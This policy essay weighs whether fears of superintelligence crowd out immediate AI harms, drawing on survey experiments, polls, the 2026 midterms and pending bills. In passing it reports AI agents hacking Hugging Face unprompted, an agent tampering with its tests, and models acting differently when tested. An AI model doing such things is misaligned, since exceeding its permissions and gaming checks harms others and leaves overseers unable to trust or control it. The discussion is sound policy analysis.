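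Democrats don't yet agree on what AI legislation to pass. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that the leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and kill switches. Lawmakers had not decided whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether the Senate needed a new committee for AI.

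Even a quick agreement would take time to have much effect. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. If Trump signed that version on 1 March 2027, the first frameworks would be due on 1 March 2028 at the earliest.

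## Whether long-term concerns compete with immediate regulation

The new Congress will have limited time for AI. If a committee spends a week on superintelligence, it has a week less for hiring software, deepfakes and electricity bills. Some critics think talk of machines taking over has for years drawn attention away from people whom AI already harms. Others think the same laws can deal with both current harms and long-term risks. The disagreement is hard to follow because people use "near-term" and "long-term" to mean several different things.

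### What near-term and long-term mean

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, separate four questions that the two words run together:

- Does the problem come from AI that exists now, or from much more advanced AI?
- Do the consequences arrive soon, or far in the future?
- Do people understand the problem fairly well, or is it speculative?
- Does it matter at any scale, or mainly because it could be enormous?

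Each answer is a matter of degree, and writers switch between the questions without noticing. Prunkl and Whittlestone found one researcher who defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how capable the AI is. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing experts who didn't expect superintelligence soon, although Bostrom had not assumed that it was close.

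Some problems are also overlooked because they don't fit neatly into either category. Suppose that software that banks use today turns down loans in the same neighbourhoods year after year. The AI is ordinary, but the inequality could last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected lasting effects of this kind.

AI-enabled cyberattacks show how a long-term concern can become a near-term one. In 2008, when Omohundro imagined a chess robot breaking into other computers to improve its play, nobody could build such a machine. A House of Lords committee has since listed cyberattacks among near-term security risks, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, though the committee may have meant attacks by humans. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick three of 24 concerns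 for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, with 26.8%. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

That attack came from existing AI and had immediate consequences, so it is near-term by the first two questions. The other two are less clear. The attack happened, but Amodei's warning that a later swarm could take over the internet is a prediction, and the possible harm is far greater than the harm so far. A legislator can write rules for agents that hack without deciding whether the problem is near-term or long-term.

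"Long-term" has also become a misleading word for fears about superintelligence. Christiano is worried about the next three years, and his concern is long-term only in that it involves more advanced AI and is uncertain.

### The claim that superintelligence is a distraction

DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, responded quickly to the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. It described the letter's concern with "powerful digital minds" as part of longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the far future. DAIR argued that this ideology ignores what AI companies are doing now, citing the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. It wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for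 what their products generate.

Margaret Mitchell, one of several researchers whose work the pause letter cited, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". The editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines. The Lords committee also thought apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, but did not rule out a catastrophe.

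DAIR's criticism of the pause letter was a little unfair, but much of it holds. The letter's question about losing control of civilisation came soon after one about automating all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones" (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). However, the letter raised jobs as a question about the future and offered nothing to workers who already had a complaint.

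The distraction claim has three premises: attention is limited, concern about superintelligence displaces concern about present harms rather than adding to it, and AI companies benefit from this displacement and so have a reason to encourage it. The first two are enough for a distraction. The third explains why it might persist and why critics suspect the motives of executives who warn about their own products.

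The first premise, that attention is fixed, is true of a legislature's calendar but less obviously true of public debate, because interest in AI can grow. If total news coverage of AI tripled and half of it were about superintelligence, coverage of everything else would rise by half.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one version of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms, in which the distraction comes from the hype and investment it creates. The paper suggests that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear, and asks why more investment would make anyone neglect present harms. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could be a distraction, but questions whether talk of existential risk made them prominent.

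There is some evidence that AI companies gain from attention to long-term concerns. OpenAI's 2023 statement on superintelligence exempted the kind of AI the company was selling. Greg Brockman, who signed that statement, later backed Leading the Future, a political network that launched with about $100 million in announced support. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the network supported candidates from both parties to influence AI regulation. Nick Penniman, head of the political reform group Issue One, summarised the industry's message as a request for rules that don't do too much.

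If the companies hoped that warnings about superintelligence would keep legislators away from their existing products, the plan has worked badly. By late 2026 the warnings had helped produce bills proposing compulsory audits, kill switches and prison sentences. President Trump, who wants very little regulation, calls AI takeover a hoax. The idea that such warnings deflect regulation may have been more accurate in 2023 than in 2026.

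### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the second premise on members of the public. In 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in quality of writing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. If existential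 headlines distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than those who read nothing.

Headlines about existential risk from AI generally did not reduce people's concern about its immediate harms. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first study they rose by 0.18 points. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

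In the second study, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and so many tests will produce some differences by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. The published figures imply that its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

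However, participants could rate every harm highly, whereas a legislator with limited time has to choose among them. Reading five headlines once is also not much like following the news for years. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes well beyond what Hoes and Gilardi measured.

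*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, interprets the study more cautiously. It treats the result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

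A later experiment suggests that talk of extinction would do little to distract people anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. In their view, people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't picture themselves in a story about extinction. They were looking for messages that mobilise people, so they did not test whether one concern displaces another. But if they are right, campaigners against superintelligence have a practical reason to talk about the harms DAIR wants discussed.

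### Which concerns voters hold

By 2026 most Americans had both long-term and immediate concerns about AI. In a September poll by AP and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Overall, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. Only about half of adults thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation.

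CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes another September poll, in which most people feared that AI would act on its own to harm humans, and even more feared that humans would use it to harm each other. Respondents wanted AI to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought that the United States had to develop it faster than China, and these goals are hard to combine without an agreement between the two countries. Earlier in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of respondents, including majorities of both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

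Like the experiments, these polls are limited because respondents can call everything important. Questions about the November elections forced more of a choice, and the answers depended heavily on the wording.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| NBC, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much data centres mattered to people's vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% a "major" factor |
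| Cygnal, after the election | What drove people's vote | 1% chose AI |

The October figure comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and the exit poll from Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The last comes from Mills, who reported what the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, told a *Newsweek* panel. The answers are compatible, because somebody who votes mainly on the cost of living can also call data centres a major factor, especially if she blames them for her electricity bill.

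Voters were much clearer when data centres were on the ballot. Mills reports that the side opposing them won 40 of 41 local contests. These results don't show opposition to superintelligence. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which people who opposed data centres in their communities explained why in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, which could cover almost any concern from chatbots to extinction.

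Still, views about the buildings and the technology are connected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the *Newsweek* panel that voters felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, and that they weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. That feeling isn't clearly a near-term or a long-term concern.

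So legislators have broad support for acting on either concern, but they probably won't lose many votes by neglecting one of them. This makes it more important to know how legislators spend their time.

### How legislators divide their attention

The bills before Congress give little sign that long-term concerns are displacing immediate ones. Crowell & Moring list proposals on data centres, workers' welfare and civil rights alongside those on frontier models. Senator Mark Warner's plans include both a fund to retrain workers and federal testing of AI models. Bills are easy to introduce and time for votes is scarcer, but immediate concerns were still reaching the floor. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres.

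Colorado retreated from its law on automated discrimination after lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. Hostility to regulation seems to have caused the retreat, which is also hard to attribute to concern about superintelligence.

Long-term concerns could displace present ones through a political bargain, even if they didn't draw attention away from them. If Congress had accepted the three-year ban on state regulation of AI development in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft in return for federal rules on catastrophic risk, people might have lost state protections against more ordinary harms, depending on what the courts counted as development. For anyone worried about distraction, clauses like this one are probably more important to watch than headlines.

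### Agreeing on laws without agreeing on reasons

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave argued in 2019 that dividing AI's problems into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, and that the connections between them deserved more attention. One connection is technical, in that a hiring model that favours people who resemble past employees and an agent that tampers with its tests both do well by a measure that isn't quite what people wanted. Another is institutional, because current regulators may have to deal with future systems. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, uses a definition of its field that covers "existing and future AI systems".

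In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same decision for different reasons. Judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment can still agree that a particular sentence is too long. Similarly, a civil rights lawyer and a researcher who fears extinction could both support independent audits, the lawyer because of biased hiring and the researcher because of loss of control.

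Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement is a stopgap, useful when action is urgent and agreement on principles is remote. It can also be too vague to have any effect. Their example is a principle that developers should ensure responsible development, which everyone can sign because it requires no one to act differently. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) notes another of their concerns, that the opportunity to shape AI policy may close as people settle into fixed views of the problem.

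A more ambitious argument is that present harms can themselves build up into a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes this as accumulative risk, in which smaller social and ethical harms add up until they pass some critical threshold. She contrasts it with the more commonly discussed decisive risk, in which a superintelligence destroys humanity or permanently cripples it in a single event. Her account overlaps with gradual disempowerment, but it starts with the harms that critics like DAIR already study.

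*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the weaker claim that present harms may not cause a catastrophe on their own but can make other dangers worse. Deepfakes are a plausible example. Christiano fears that people won't know whom to believe when a government tries to shut down an AI system. They would find it even harder to judge if years of fake videos had already destroyed their trust in evidence. A law against deepfakes would then slightly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, even if its sponsors had never considered that risk.

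These arguments show that the concerns are connected, but not how much money or time each deserves. Almost any harm might contribute to some later disaster, and nobody has found Kasirzadeh's thresholds or measured the distance to them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* itself calls for estimates of the likelihood of each route to disaster.

### Where the aims fit together and where they conflict

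Incident reporting and audits are good candidates for a shared agenda, but bias and loss of control call for different reporting rules and different auditing skills. A rule that covers only deaths and billion-dollar losses would not require reports about hiring software. An auditor looking for bias might compare how often a tool selects applicants from different groups. If it picks 50 of 100 younger applicants and 30 of 100 older ones, the older group's selection rate is only 60% of the younger group's, and the gap needs an explanation. An auditor looking for loss of control has to find out whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, which can't be measured by comparing selection rates.

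The two kinds of audit can share the legal structure around them, such as a right to enter a company and see its records, rules against hiring a friendly auditor, and penalties for lying. Liability for AI agents may be a better example of one rule serving both concerns. Crowell & Moring describe two bills that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents involved in hacking. Victims could recover their losses, and developers would have a reason to keep their agents under control. But Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, warned the *Newsweek* panel that liability would be inadequate for an existential risk, presumably because nobody could sue after such a disaster.

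Open release, in which a developer lets anyone download a model, is a harder case. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the centralisation of power (23.5%) as their concerns. Open release makes the first worse, because criminals can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies, but it eases the second, because universities and small companies no longer depend on a few developers. Outsiders can also examine a downloaded model for bias without asking permission. A partial compromise is to provide the documentation of training data and designs that DAIR asked for, which a developer could do without giving away the model. But documentation does not help a small company that wants its own model, so the conflict over power remains.

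Limits on data centres attract support from people who want different results. A resident who objects to noise and water use is satisfied if the company builds somewhere else. Someone who fears superintelligence considers the same computers just as dangerous in another county, and more dangerous in a country that refuses inspections. Rules that make developers pay the full cost of their electricity would help the resident, but a rich company might pay and, with less local opposition, build faster than before.

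Neighbours might accept fifty small data centres more easily than one enormous one, but inspectors enforcing a limit on training would prefer the enormous one because small sites look like ordinary factories. A national moratorium like the one Sanders proposes would satisfy both groups for a while. It would also limit the computing available for medicine and other uses that many of the same voters want. Mamo doubted that local opposition amounted to a demand for a national ban, since some places are seeking the investment.

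### First steps or false assurance

Modest laws might help bring about stronger ones. Officials who spend three years reading safety frameworks learn what a good one looks like and which companies leave things out. Courts settle what counts as a frontier model. One state's law can also put pressure on other states. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that state laws had made her more optimistic about a federal law.

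The opposite worry is that a weak law makes people complacent. Companies can tell customers that they comply, voters assume that someone is in charge, and legislators move on. Penniman argued against regulating AI gradually, one issue at a time. He said he could see why legislators would start with children, but he thought time would move very quickly and wanted a dedicated agency to evaluate systems before deployment.

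The state laws provide evidence for both views. Illinois built on California's law by adding an audit requirement, but New York's legislators dropped their ban on releasing unreasonably risky models when they brought their bill closer to California's.

A modest law could reassure legislators and make them less likely to pass a strong one, but a rough calculation suggests that this effect would have to be quite large before people would be better off without the modest law. Suppose a modest law would cut the risk of losing control by 10% and a strong one would cut it by half, and that Congress has a 40% chance of passing the strong law if it doesn't pass the modest one first. Waiting for the strong law then reduces the risk by 20% on average. If Congress passes the modest law first and the chance of a strong one falls to 25%, the average reduction is still 20%, so the modest law does harm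 only if it lowers that chance below 25%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the modest law's benefits to people who suffer ordinary harms, which would count in its favour.

A law is much less likely to become a ceiling on regulation if officials can tighten it and it leaves stronger state laws in force. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would be hard to tighten because its computing threshold could only be raised, which would exempt more models.

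Time is the harder problem for the gradual approach. Under that text, the first federal safety frameworks would appear in March 2028 at the earliest. That may be a reasonable start for someone who expects superintelligence in 2050, but if Christiano is right about the next three years, nearly half of that time would pass before the first framework appeared. According to AP, a new group called Irreplaceable is spending a seven-figure sum on a campaign to halt all frontier development, and its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow Congress enough time to write good laws. A pause would solve the timing problem, but Congress would have to pass the most difficult measure first.
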